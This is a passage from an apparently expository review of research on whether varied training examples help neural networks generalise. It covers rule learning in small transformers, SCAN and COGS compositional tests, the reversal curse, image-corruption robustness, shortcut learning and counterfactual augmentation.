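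| What varied | Vocabulary | Flip rate with least variety | Flip rate with most variety | Did the least varied model pass an ordinary test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10,000 | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 | No |
| Vocabulary size | 50 to 10,000 | 0% at 50, 5% at 100 | close to 100% from 500 | Yes |
| Number of rules | 100 | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 | Yes |
| Role-token bias | not given in the main text | near 0% at 100% bias | 98% at 0% bias | Yes |

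The model in the first row, trained on 200 examples, memorised its training prompts and failed on new ones, so its low flip rate adds little information. The other rows are more interesting because those models answered new prompts correctly with little or no sign of the mechanism.

The two rules were the original three-token patterns, while the ten were five-token patterns such as ABCBA. Some of the rise from 5 to 95 per cent could therefore come from the longer patterns and not from the number of rules.

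### Right answers without the rule

Li and Webb built a shortcut called role-token bias into the training data. At 100 per cent bias, half the tokens appear only as A and the other half only as B. The model can then identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with any other token. If the third token is an A token, the pattern is ABA. In-distribution accuracy was close to perfect at every level of bias.

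The reversed-role test detects the shortcut by swapping the two sets of tokens. Suppose "kip" and "lo" were always A in training and "dax" and "fen" were always B. The reversed prompt "dax kip dax fen lo" has the pattern ABA, so the right answer is "fen". A model using the shortcut treats "dax" as a sign of ABB and answers "lo". With a vocabulary of 100 and two rules, models trained at 100 per cent bias failed this test. Models with larger vocabularies passed it at every level of bias, even though the shortcut would have given them perfect training scores too.

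The amount the model has to memorise would explain the difference. The shortcut requires it to store a role for every token, which means 100 roles for 100 tokens and 10,000 for 10,000. Comparing the third token with the first two takes the same procedure whatever the vocabulary size.

The flip rates for bias are harder to interpret because the main text does not give their vocabulary size. The appendix shows how they develop during training for a vocabulary of 100, but elsewhere Li and Webb report a flip rate of only 5 per cent for that vocabulary without bias, which doesn't match the 98 per cent here. The bias experiments used 5 million training prompts rather than 2 million, which may partly explain the difference. If the figures come from a larger vocabulary, then models with a flip rate near zero passed the reversed-role test, and the flip rate would be a poor guide to whether a model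 has the rule. The behavioural result for the vocabulary of 100 does not depend on this.

A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one because the intervention changes the model's state at only one position. A model that compared the tokens elsewhere would score zero even if it followed the rule. For small vocabularies without bias, the flip rate is the only evidence that models got the right answers without a rule-like mechanism, because there are no fixed roles to reverse.

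With a small vocabulary, models could still plausibly use a method other than the rule, such as memorizing the openings of prompts. A vocabulary of 100 tokens allows only 19,800 three-token openings, so each appears about 100 times in 2 million training prompts. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million openings, and at most 1 per cent can appear in training. Li and Webb say only that the early method relied on simple token statistics, so it isn't clear whether the models stored anything like a list of openings.

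### Rules that arrive late

When Li and Webb kept training the models with vocabularies of 50 and 100, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. They compare this to grokking, a term Alethea Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 for networks that fit their training data early but generalise only after much more training. In grokking, accuracy on new examples jumps late, but in these models it was already high when the mechanism changed, so the test score alone would not have revealed the change.

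Model size made a large difference. At a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0 per cent when its accuracy levelled off, and the rise took about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer model with about half a million weights took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when its accuracy levelled off. Li and Webb suggest that the two-layer model was too small to use the statistical method, while the larger model could use it until pressure towards a more compact solution made it switch. They did not test where such pressure would come from, and their training included no explicit penalty on large weights.

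Long training therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment. The regression and Markov-chain models went from using the rule to relying on memorised tasks, while the ABA models went from a statistical method to the rule. The training loss probably explains the difference. In noisy regression, a network that has stored the training tasks can beat the rule on those tasks, so further training favours memorising. In the ABA task without bias, the rule already answers every prompt correctly, and no other method can do better. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, ΔL is then zero or negative, so the simpler method keeps its advantage however long training lasts. If this explanation is right, longer training on variants helps when the rule answers all of them perfectly and can do harm when it doesn't.

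### From small networks to large models

All the networks in these experiments started from random weights, so any rule they learned came from the variants and not from earlier training. The experiments also show that a small network can learn a rule even when memorising would give a lower training loss, and that it can score almost perfectly by using a shortcut.

Li and Webb name data diversity, not architecture, as the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Their evidence is that a fully connected network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent at a vocabulary of 10,000, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks fail on symbols they never saw in training, but Li and Webb did not test that case. They drew their prompts from a fixed vocabulary, so their network only had to handle familiar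 tokens in new combinations. Architecture may still matter for unfamiliar tokens.

These thresholds are unlikely to carry over to language models. They range from about 40 tasks to more than 16,000 in these small problems, and they depend on the number of dimensions, the noise, the size of the network and how quickly its circuits form. They would also be hard to apply because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a good way to divide a large collection of text into tasks and measure their diversity. The toy problems also have one rule and usually one obvious alternative to it, whereas a maths problem in ordinary language may have dozens of shortcuts, each needing different variants to rule it out.

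It is also unclear how a model's size affects the variety it needs. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that giving a small transformer more capacity raised the threshold they measured. These results suggest that large models need more variety, but large models are also trained on far more varied data, and none of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

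Li and Webb's models also developed heads that recognise a pattern, but not the two further types of head that large language models use to apply it to new tokens. Li and Webb suspect that those types need a greater variety of rules, as well as of tokens, but have not yet tested this.

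## Can varied examples teach a model to recombine what it knows?

The small networks in the experiments above mostly had to learn one rule at a time, but language has many rules that apply to each other's results. Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and has just learned the verb "jump" can follow the instruction "jump twice" without ever having heard it. Linguists call language compositional because the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Compositional generalisation is a model's ability to handle new combinations of parts it was trained on.

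### The SCAN test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a small artificial language called SCAN to test for this ability. A network has to translate commands into sequences of actions, so "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. A short grammar generates every command and its correct output, so an experimenter can leave any type of command out of training and know exactly how a model that had learned the rules would translate it.

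Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and tested them at three levels of difference from the training data.

| Level of test | What the training data left out | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Wider range | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% |
| New kind of variation | Every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

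The first result held even with few commands in training, as one network trained on only 4 per cent of them still got about 93 per cent of the rest right. The networks had trouble with long commands partly because they stopped too early. When the experimenters forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

The "jump" result made SCAN famous. The training data contained many copies of "jump" on its own, plus "run twice", "walk opposite left" and every other combination for the other verbs. The networks still almost never carried out "jump twice". They were recurrent networks from 2017 with no other training, so their score is not a guide to how current language models would perform. The result is still useful because the language is simple enough to trace why the networks failed.

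One clue is that the networks had no such trouble with "turn left". They also saw this command only on its own, yet the best of them got 90.3 per cent of its combinations right. The action LTURN occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had many examples of how it combines with other actions. JUMP, by contrast, occurred in only one answer. Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal vectors for different commands using cosine similarity, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it learned about them to "jump".

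Even the success with "turn left" was odd. In a typical run, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", though a person who understood the first would presumably understand the second.

Lake and Baroni then tried the usual fix, adding some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining "jump" commands right, with 16 it got 77.8 per cent, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. A network that had learned the rule would have needed none of these examples. The next new verb would presumably need its own examples too.

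Repeating the same example did not help either. In a small English–French experiment, Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with its French translation, to the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

### Swapping fragments between examples

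A program can produce the missing examples. The one in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) cuts a fragment out of a training example, which leaves a template with gaps. It then looks for two fragments that fill the same gaps somewhere in the data. In SCAN, "walk" with the answer WALK and "jump" with the answer JUMP are both complete examples, so the program treats them as interchangeable. It can then replace "walk" with "jump" in other examples and change the answer to match. "Walk thrice", with the answer WALK WALK WALK, becomes "jump thrice", with the answer JUMP JUMP JUMP.

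This added 395 examples to the 12,620 in the "jump" training set and raised accuracy from 0 to 87 per cent. On a similar test with the phrase "around right", accuracy rose from 0 to 82 per cent. Those gains are large for so few examples, but Lake and Baroni got similar gains with 32 combined commands, though they also showed the network "jump" commands more often than others.

The rule that "jump" behaves like "walk" is in the program, and the network only receives the program's output. The program relies on three training examples, the single-word commands "run", "walk" and "look". Andreas points out that without them it could not create any new "jump" commands, and test accuracy would fall to zero. He also calls the substitution principle "obviously wrong" as a general claim about language. The program would treat many English nouns and verbs as interchangeable because of pairs such as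 the noun "record" and the verb "record". The principle only has to be right often enough for the good examples it produces to outweigh the bad ones.

The benefits were smaller on real questions. In one task, the model turned English questions about US geography into database queries. When no query in the test set had appeared in training, the new examples raised accuracy from 39 to 49 per cent. When test queries could also appear in training, accuracy stayed at 68 per cent. On SCHOLAR, a second set of database questions, the method had no effect, and accuracy on unseen queries remained at 3 per cent. Andreas attributes this to those queries having few nested parts that the program could reuse elsewhere.

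### Adding more verbs

Fragment swapping gives the network more information about "jump". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, instead gave it more information about other verbs. SCAN has only three other verbs that follow the same grammar as "jump", namely "walk", "run" and "look". The researchers added more, such as "swim" and "clap", and removed other examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only as a single-word command, and the test stayed the same.

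As the number of verbs increased, both transformers and recurrent networks got better at combining "jump" with other words, until their accuracy was nearly perfect. About 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number, could be enough for high accuracy. So three verbs were apparently too few for the networks to learn that verbs are a category, even with more examples of each.

With more verbs in training, the internal vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, as this explanation would predict. A network that represents "jump" much as it represents "walk" is more likely to treat it the same way. Patel and colleagues offer this as a possible cause, since they did not investigate why training moves the vectors.

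The extra verbs had to appear in enough different commands. Models did poorly when trained on an unbalanced set in which a tenth of the verbs had 500 combined examples each, another 30 per cent had 10, and the rest had only one. So adding many new words with one example each works less well than adding fewer words with many examples each. Larger models also did worse on "jump" than smaller ones, though all were nearly perfect on a random split. Adding verbs reduced this overfitting.

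Patel and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps the benefit when it is later trained on narrower data. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN data, which has three other verbs and shows "jump" only on its own. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the model generalised very poorly. When it could change only the word vectors and the output layer, accuracy was nearly perfect. The first stage had therefore taught the model something general enough to apply to new words, but fine-tuning all the weights on few variants undid this.

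### Training on many invented grammars

In both repairs, every word keeps its meaning throughout training. Lake and Baroni's 2017 paper had suggested going further by exposing a network to many learning environments with similar rules, so that it would have to learn what the environments have in common. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature* in 2023.

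Each training episode has its own small invented grammar. The network is given a few example instructions with their outputs, then has to carry out new instructions in the same language. In one episode "dax" might stand for a red circle, and in the next it might mean "repeat three times". Memorising the meaning of "dax" therefore doesn't help, and the network can only do well across episodes by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them.

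Lake and Baroni gave people the same kind of task. People and the network both got about four in five answers right. Both sometimes translated word by word or kept the original word order when the grammar required a different one. Their errors were similar partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the network's training answers.

The method almost eliminated errors on tests like the one with "jump". Practice on many grammars taught the network to use new words in familiar ways, which is a more general skill than knowing about "jump". But the network still failed completely on SCAN's longer action sequences and on new sentence structures in COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that it does not automatically handle forms of generalisation it has not practised.

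### Recovering the test or enabling generalisation

All three repairs raise the score on "jump", but only some leave the original test intact. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that this difference tends to be unclear in research on data augmentation. An augmentation method can do well by recreating test items and adding them to the training data, so that the model does not need to generalise. Patel and colleagues' extra verbs leave the test intact because they add no combined "jump" command to the training data.

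Fragment swapping lies somewhere in between. Andreas found that his program had recreated 5 per cent of the test items for "jump" and 1 per cent for "around right". Direct copies therefore explain at most 5 of the 87 percentage points. But the program also created other combined "jump" commands, so the test was much closer to a new instance than before.

The overlap between training and test items can be far greater. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) reports it for the SCAN test with long action sequences. Before augmentation, none of the test's action sequences appeared in the training data. With two of the paper's three ways of sampling new examples, all of them did, although only about 10 per cent of the test commands appeared there. A high score with either of those two methods would not show that a model can produce sequences longer than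 those in its training data.

Moisio and colleagues asked which properties of the training data help when no test items leak into it. They propose type diversity, the number of different constructions that can build a given type of phrase. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built by the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" is built by another. Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives a new example but adds no type diversity.

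They also tested on COGS, which is closer to natural language than SCAN. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Its answers have few dependencies between one action and the next, so a simple model can do well without combining meanings in any interesting way. In COGS's training data, noun phrases with a preposition occur only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Transformers trained on the original data got none of these right, and earlier researchers had concluded that new structures are much harder for transformers than new words.

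Moisio and colleagues added constructions to the training data one at a time, always keeping prepositional phrases out of subjects. They trained 12 transformers on each version. Each row below includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Example | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | a cup on a table | 1.7% | 1.7 |
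| Participle phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| Participle phrases in objects too | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | a small mouse | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| Verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two artificial constructions | the dog a2 a deck | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The first row is a control for size. Swapping words in the original data produced a set with 60 per cent more sentences, but accuracy did not improve. Tenses are another control because they vary the verbs but not the noun phrases. The rise in accuracy after adding them was small compared with the spread between runs.

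The two rows with participle phrases suggest how the extra constructions work. Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" helped more when they appeared in both subjects and objects than when they appeared only in subjects. The difference was larger in an earlier version of the experiment, where accuracy was 32.0 per cent with phrases in both positions and 0.2 per cent with phrases only in subjects. A construction that occurs in both positions is evidence that whatever can be an object can also be a subject. If participle phrases occur only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, nothing in the data shows that the two belong to the same category.

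However, the artificial phrases in the last row have a noun, a linking word and another noun, just like "a cat on a mat", and their logical formulas have a similar form. The final jump to 92.4 per cent could owe as much to this resemblance as to the extra variety of constructions, and the experiment does not separate the two.

A second experiment compared words and structures directly. Moisio and colleagues created 120 versions of the SCAN training data, of roughly equal size, and trained 14 transformers on each. They held out one verb ("jump"), one modifier ("opposite") and one invented instruction that reorders three phrases, except for one simple example of each. Learning what "opposite" does from a single example is close to learning a new rule, which is the furthest of the four levels of test.

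In all three cases, accuracy rose from between about 0 and 3 per cent with little variety of the relevant type to roughly 60 to 90 per cent with the most. New structures were no harder than new words when the training data had similar variety of each. The improvement for "opposite" levelled off at about 60 added modifiers. Moisio and colleagues suspect this is because the later additions all produced longer action sequences than "opposite" does, so they had less in common with it.

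Other types of variety could help a little or do harm. Adding 90 modifiers raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 per cent when the training set had ten added verbs, but lowered it from 93 to 76 per cent when there were 90 added verbs. The size of the training set was fixed, so more modifiers meant fewer examples of everything else. A developer with a limited number of training examples therefore has to choose which kind of variety to include, and the best choice depends on what the model will have to generalise to.

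The results were more modest on SLOG, a harder collection of sentence-structure tests. Average accuracy rose from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent, partly because the format of the formulas changed. Accuracy on one test rose from nearly zero to about 80 per cent, but on another, with relative clauses in subjects, it reached only 1.8 per cent. Accuracy usually levelled off below 100 per cent, and Moisio and colleagues do not claim that enough type diversity would give transformers perfect or human-level compositional generalisation.

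### From words to facts

The extra verbs helped the model with "jump", although none of the new examples contained that word. If the same were true of facts, a developer could improve the model's use of some facts in a training set by rewording others. Two experiments that tested this with facts about invented people had opposite results.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2024), trained language models from scratch on biographies of fictional people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of those people and tested them on questions about the rest. Models trained on one biography per person could recite the text but mostly failed to answer the new questions, while models trained on several rewordings of each biography could answer them. In a further experiment, only some people's biographies were reworded, and this made the facts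 about people with a single biography retrievable too.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse* (2024), fine-tuned language models on invented celebrities. For one set of celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For a second set, the training data included both orders, in separate examples. The second set could have taught the models that such statements work in either direction. But when given a description from the first set, the models could not supply the name.

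Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the reversal experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model released in 2024. The model had to choose between the right name and three wrong ones. It scored close to chance before fine-tuning and close to zero afterwards. It had learned a shortcut from the variants meant to demonstrate the rule. It always preferred names it had been trained to predict, whatever the description was. Those were presumably names from the second set, which had followed descriptions in training.

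A likely reason for the difference is that the tests require different kinds of retrieval. In the biography experiment, the model always goes from a name to a fact. Rewording can teach it a better way to store facts under names, which it can also use for people with only one biography. For reversal, the model needs a link from a particular description to a particular name. Examples about other people do not create that link, much as training on three digits did not change the connections that Marcus's network needed for the fourth.

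The two experiments also differ in that one trained models from scratch on a very large number of people, while the other fine-tuned existing models on a few dozen. The second set of celebrities might have been too small, since small networks can need thousands of tasks before they learn a rule. That explanation is less likely given *Part 3.2* (2025), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on reversed questions about many invented people and found that the models still could not answer such questions about the others.

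### Variants that the model writes itself

A language model can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues put the whole celebrity training set into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right name almost every time. The model therefore already had a usable rule for reversal, but it could apply the rule only to text in its prompt, not to facts that fine-tuning had stored in its weights.

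Lampinen and colleagues used this difference to produce better training data. In the local version of their method, a language model reads one sentence at a time and writes rewordings and reversals of it. In the global version, the model has the entire training set in its prompt and infers what follows from combining one document with the others. They then fine-tuned the model on the original data together with these inferences. After this training, the model did about as well on the celebrity test as it had with all the data in its prompt.

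This is a large practical gain, but by Moisio and colleagues' distinction it mostly recovers the test items. The instructions for the local version include a worked example that turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", so a model that follows them will write the reversed statements that are tested. The generalising happens in the prompt, before fine-tuning, which then stores the results. Lampinen and colleagues similarly say that the reversals were always implicit in the data and that the extra computation makes them easier to access.

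The method also depends on how well the model can reason from its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger test from about 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense words so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. The 2,200 training documents contained facts equivalent to "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". The model generally did better with the data in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, and often better still after fine-tuning with the added inferences. The gains were largest for reversals and for conclusions that combine two facts. When the only fact given about a category was its parent category, putting the documents in the prompt barely helped, and the test stayed difficult even with augmentation.

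Plain fine-tuning scored somewhat above chance on reversals here, better than it had with the celebrities. Facts about the same category support each other, so a model that has learned that eagles have wings has another way to infer that they are birds. The failure with the celebrities may therefore overstate how badly fine-tuned models reverse facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge.

The arrangement of the variants also affects the results. When one document contained several rewordings of a fact, splitting them into separate training examples improved accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model learns less from a sentence when the preceding text makes it easy to predict. Without augmentation, splitting the documents sometimes made results worse.

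All these experiments used two sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and most used nonsense words, which seem to make it harder for a model to use a long prompt. On some tests, the smaller model did worse with the data in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, but it still benefited from augmentation. Lampinen and colleagues did not test newer models that reason at length before answering.

Lampinen and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt to teach a procedure instead of facts. They invented a variation on differentiation in which, for example, bˣ becomes xᵇ, and tested the model on combinations of functions that were absent from training. The model was about as accurate on these as on new examples of familiar combinations. With eight training examples, accuracy improved when a program added a note before each answer saying which types of function the problem contained. The same notes placed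 after the answer did not give that improvement, so they may help by having the model write out a useful step before it answers. Notes written by a language model did not help either, although the researchers had not tuned the prompt that produced them.

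## When one failure is patched with examples, what happens to the next?

Moisio and colleagues added constructions to find out what helps a model to generalise. Developers more often start from a failure. If an image classifier does badly on grainy photographs, they add grain to the training pictures, retrain it and test it on grainy photographs again. The score usually goes up, but the retest is only a new-instance test. To find out whether the classifier now handles poor pictures in general, they have to test it on a flaw that the new examples did not target, such as blur. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers, on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and on robots that follow written instructions.

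### Two kinds of noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and neural networks recognised photographs degraded in twelve ways, including blur, rotation and noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or car. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on most of the distortions. The researchers then trained copies of a standard image network from scratch, each on one distortion, and every copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on.

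Those copies did badly on other kinds of noise. Uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions did not help. Two more networks trained on eight types of picture and did well on all of them, but got only 11 to 14 per cent right on the one type of noise left out. Guessing would give about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70 per cent.

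Geirhos and colleagues did not establish what the networks had learned, but two simple photo filters show how this could happen. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours removes a lot of uniform noise, because the random changes tend to cancel out. It works poorly on salt-and-pepper noise, where a few black pixels are enough to distort the average. Discarding pure black and white pixels removes salt-and-pepper noise but does almost nothing against uniform noise. A network that learned something like one of these filters would do very well on the noise it was trained on and badly on the other.

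Geirhos and colleagues collected no human data on salt-and-pepper noise and relied on informal comparisons with people. They also trained their networks from scratch. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar experiment on ViT-B/16, a Google image model already trained on millions of pictures. Separate copies were trained further on 10,000 pictures with either blur or noise. Each copy became more confident in the right answer on corruptions similar to those in its further training, but training on one family neither helped nor hurt on the other. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. Blur and noise are less alike than two kinds of noise, though, so the experiment does not show whether a pretrained model would still fail to generalize from one kind of noise to another.

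### Wider variety and contaminated tests

Some image augmentations are much more varied than a single type of noise. For example, they apply several random edits at once or repaint a photograph in the style of another picture. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares several of these methods with ordinary training. Every method that still produced some pictures close to the originals improved overall robustness, measured across corruptions, deliberate attacks and changes of visual style. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined repainting with computer-generated pictures and reached 93.54 per cent on a standard test of corrupted images.

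It is hard to tell how much of this is transfer, because the augmentations can resemble the test. Siedel and colleagues' test does not include repainting, but they also combined their method with TrivialAugment. This common set of edits includes changes in brightness and contrast, which are both in the test. In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found that some augmentations did well on ImageNet-C, the usual test of this type, only because they were similar to its corruptions.

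Models trained on pictures from the web raise the same problem even without deliberate augmentation. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web is full of blurred and badly compressed photographs, so ImageNet-C no longer tests these models on anything new. They built a replacement with six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people still did better on the strongest version of one that redraws the picture in bent vertical lines.

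This is the opposite of the 2018 result, and the test used a new kind of variation. Very broad training data may therefore prepare models for new kinds of variation, which training on eight types of picture could not do. The comparison does not prove this, because the newer models are also larger and have different architectures. They also made different mistakes from people, which suggests they recognise the distorted objects differently.

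Li, Klein and colleagues also fine-tuned one large model on the six distortions to check that the distorted pictures still held enough information to be classified. Its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on stickers and from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on tiles. They do not recommend this as a repair, and they suspect that the model learned cues that people would not use. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can improve accuracy on the distortions used in training, even when the pictures are very strange. Because the training covered all six distortions, it cannot show whether the improvement would extend to a seventh.

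### Repairing one group of pictures

Other repairs target a group of pictures on which a model is unusually weak. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for groups that are rare in the data and that the model classifies less accurately than average. An image generator edits ordinary training pictures to match the weak group, for example by changing an object's colour, and a second model discards faulty edits. The classifier then trains again on the original and edited pictures.

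In one experiment, a small network that sorted photographs of ten kinds of object was weak on pink objects and objects made of fabric. After the researchers added 100 edited pictures to the 10,400 originals, accuracy rose from 69.90 to 74.76 per cent on pink objects and from 65.85 to 75.61 per cent on fabric. Accuracy stayed the same on objects photographed against rocks, which the added pictures did not target. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains are concentrated on the targeted groups.

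These percentages are based on small numbers of pictures. The network's test set had 2,600 pictures, and by the paper's definition a weak group could be at most 5 per cent of it. The percentages for pink objects are consistent with 72 and then 77 right answers out of 103, a gain of five pictures. The gain on fabric was between four and twelve pictures. Accuracy on the whole test set rose from 71.81 to 74.08 per cent, or 59 pictures, so most of the improvement was outside the two groups. Either the repair spread further than Xu and colleagues think, or much of the change was ordinary variation between training runs. They also used the same pictures to find the weak groups and to measure the repair. This tends to make a repair look more effective than it was, because a group that did badly partly by chance will usually do better the next time.

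Adding examples of a group can also lower accuracy on that group. In another task, models had to detect whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. Yellow hair and red hair were both rare in the data, but of these two groups, CLIP, a well-known image model, did poorly only on the yellow-haired one. Adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 percentage points. Adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points, although it helped a little on some other groups. The drop was small, but it means a developer can't assume that more pictures of a group will help that group. Xu and colleagues also warn that a simpler repair, retraining on the pictures a model got wrong, can make it worse on pictures it used to get right.

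### Aiming at the shortcut

A classifier that does poorly on one group of examples is often relying on a shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate counterexamples to such shortcuts. A program edits a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher (a person or another model) checks whether the feature that should decide the answer has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier was relying on something else, and the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label.

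One of their five datasets contains microscope pictures of follicles from rat ovaries. The classifier should tell two stages of growth apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles also get bigger as they grow, and size alone gives the right answer for 82 per cent of the pictures. Bender and colleagues scored the classifier by its average accuracy over four groups, small and big follicles at each stage, so a classifier that used only size would get 50 per cent. Their method raised the score from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent, while random variations from an image generator left it at 65.9. The targeted counterexamples helped on all five datasets, and the random variations made no difference on three.

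This fits the theory of augmentation, in which variants help only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. But the method needs a good teacher. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing. In most of the experiments, the teacher had trained on data without the shortcut, which a developer with a real problem would rarely have. The tests also mainly checked whether the classifier had stopped using the shortcut targeted by the counterexamples, not how it handled other changes to the pictures.

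### Word overlap and edited sentences

Language researchers went through the same cycle with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first generally follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which have the same words but different meanings. R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test set called HANS from such cases in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did well on the standard test but very badly on HANS when the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

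In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), Junghyun Min and colleagues tried to correct BERT's reliance on word overlap. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from the standard training data and added the results to the training set. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS cases that depend on word order from 28 to 73 per cent without lowering its score on the standard test. BERT also improved on some constructions that the new examples did not contain. Min and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT already represented sentence structure, and that the original training data had done too little to make BERT use it. BERT still got about a quarter of the word-order cases wrong, all of them involving the same word-overlap shortcut.

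Min and colleagues targeted a shortcut they had already identified, but in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton tried to remove shortcuts without identifying them first. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little else as possible, and to make similarly small edits that changed the labels of sentence pairs in natural language inference. Whatever stays the same in both versions, such as the film's genre, can't explain the change in the label. Models trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Models trained on both did well on both and relied less on genre.

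But new edited reviews are still close to the training data. William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman tested models on examples less like the training data in their 2020 paper, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. (SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs.) Because extra examples often help whatever they contain, they compared models trained on edited pairs with models trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs. The advantage of edited data disappeared, and on some challenge examples it made models less robust.

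Nitish Joshi and He He explained why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). People usually edit good features, but only a few of them. Suppose, in an invented example, that most editors turn a good review into a bad one by replacing "wonderful" with "terrible". The sentence "I checked my watch every ten minutes" also signals a bad review, but nobody edits it, so, like the genre, it stays the same in the training data when the label changes. The model learns to rely on the edited words and may fail to learn the other evidence. Joshi and He found that edited data could prevent models from learning good features that the editors had left alone, and could even strengthen existing shortcuts. More edits of the same kind would not help, but a wider range of edits might.

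### Rewording instructions for robots

The repair that generalised furthest was in a robotics study, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tested OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. For each set of ten simulated tasks, a version of OpenVLA had trained on only one wording per task, and the usual benchmark tests it on those same ten wordings. On tasks that involve picking up the right bowl, it succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time with the original wording and 47.6 per cent with a reworded instruction.

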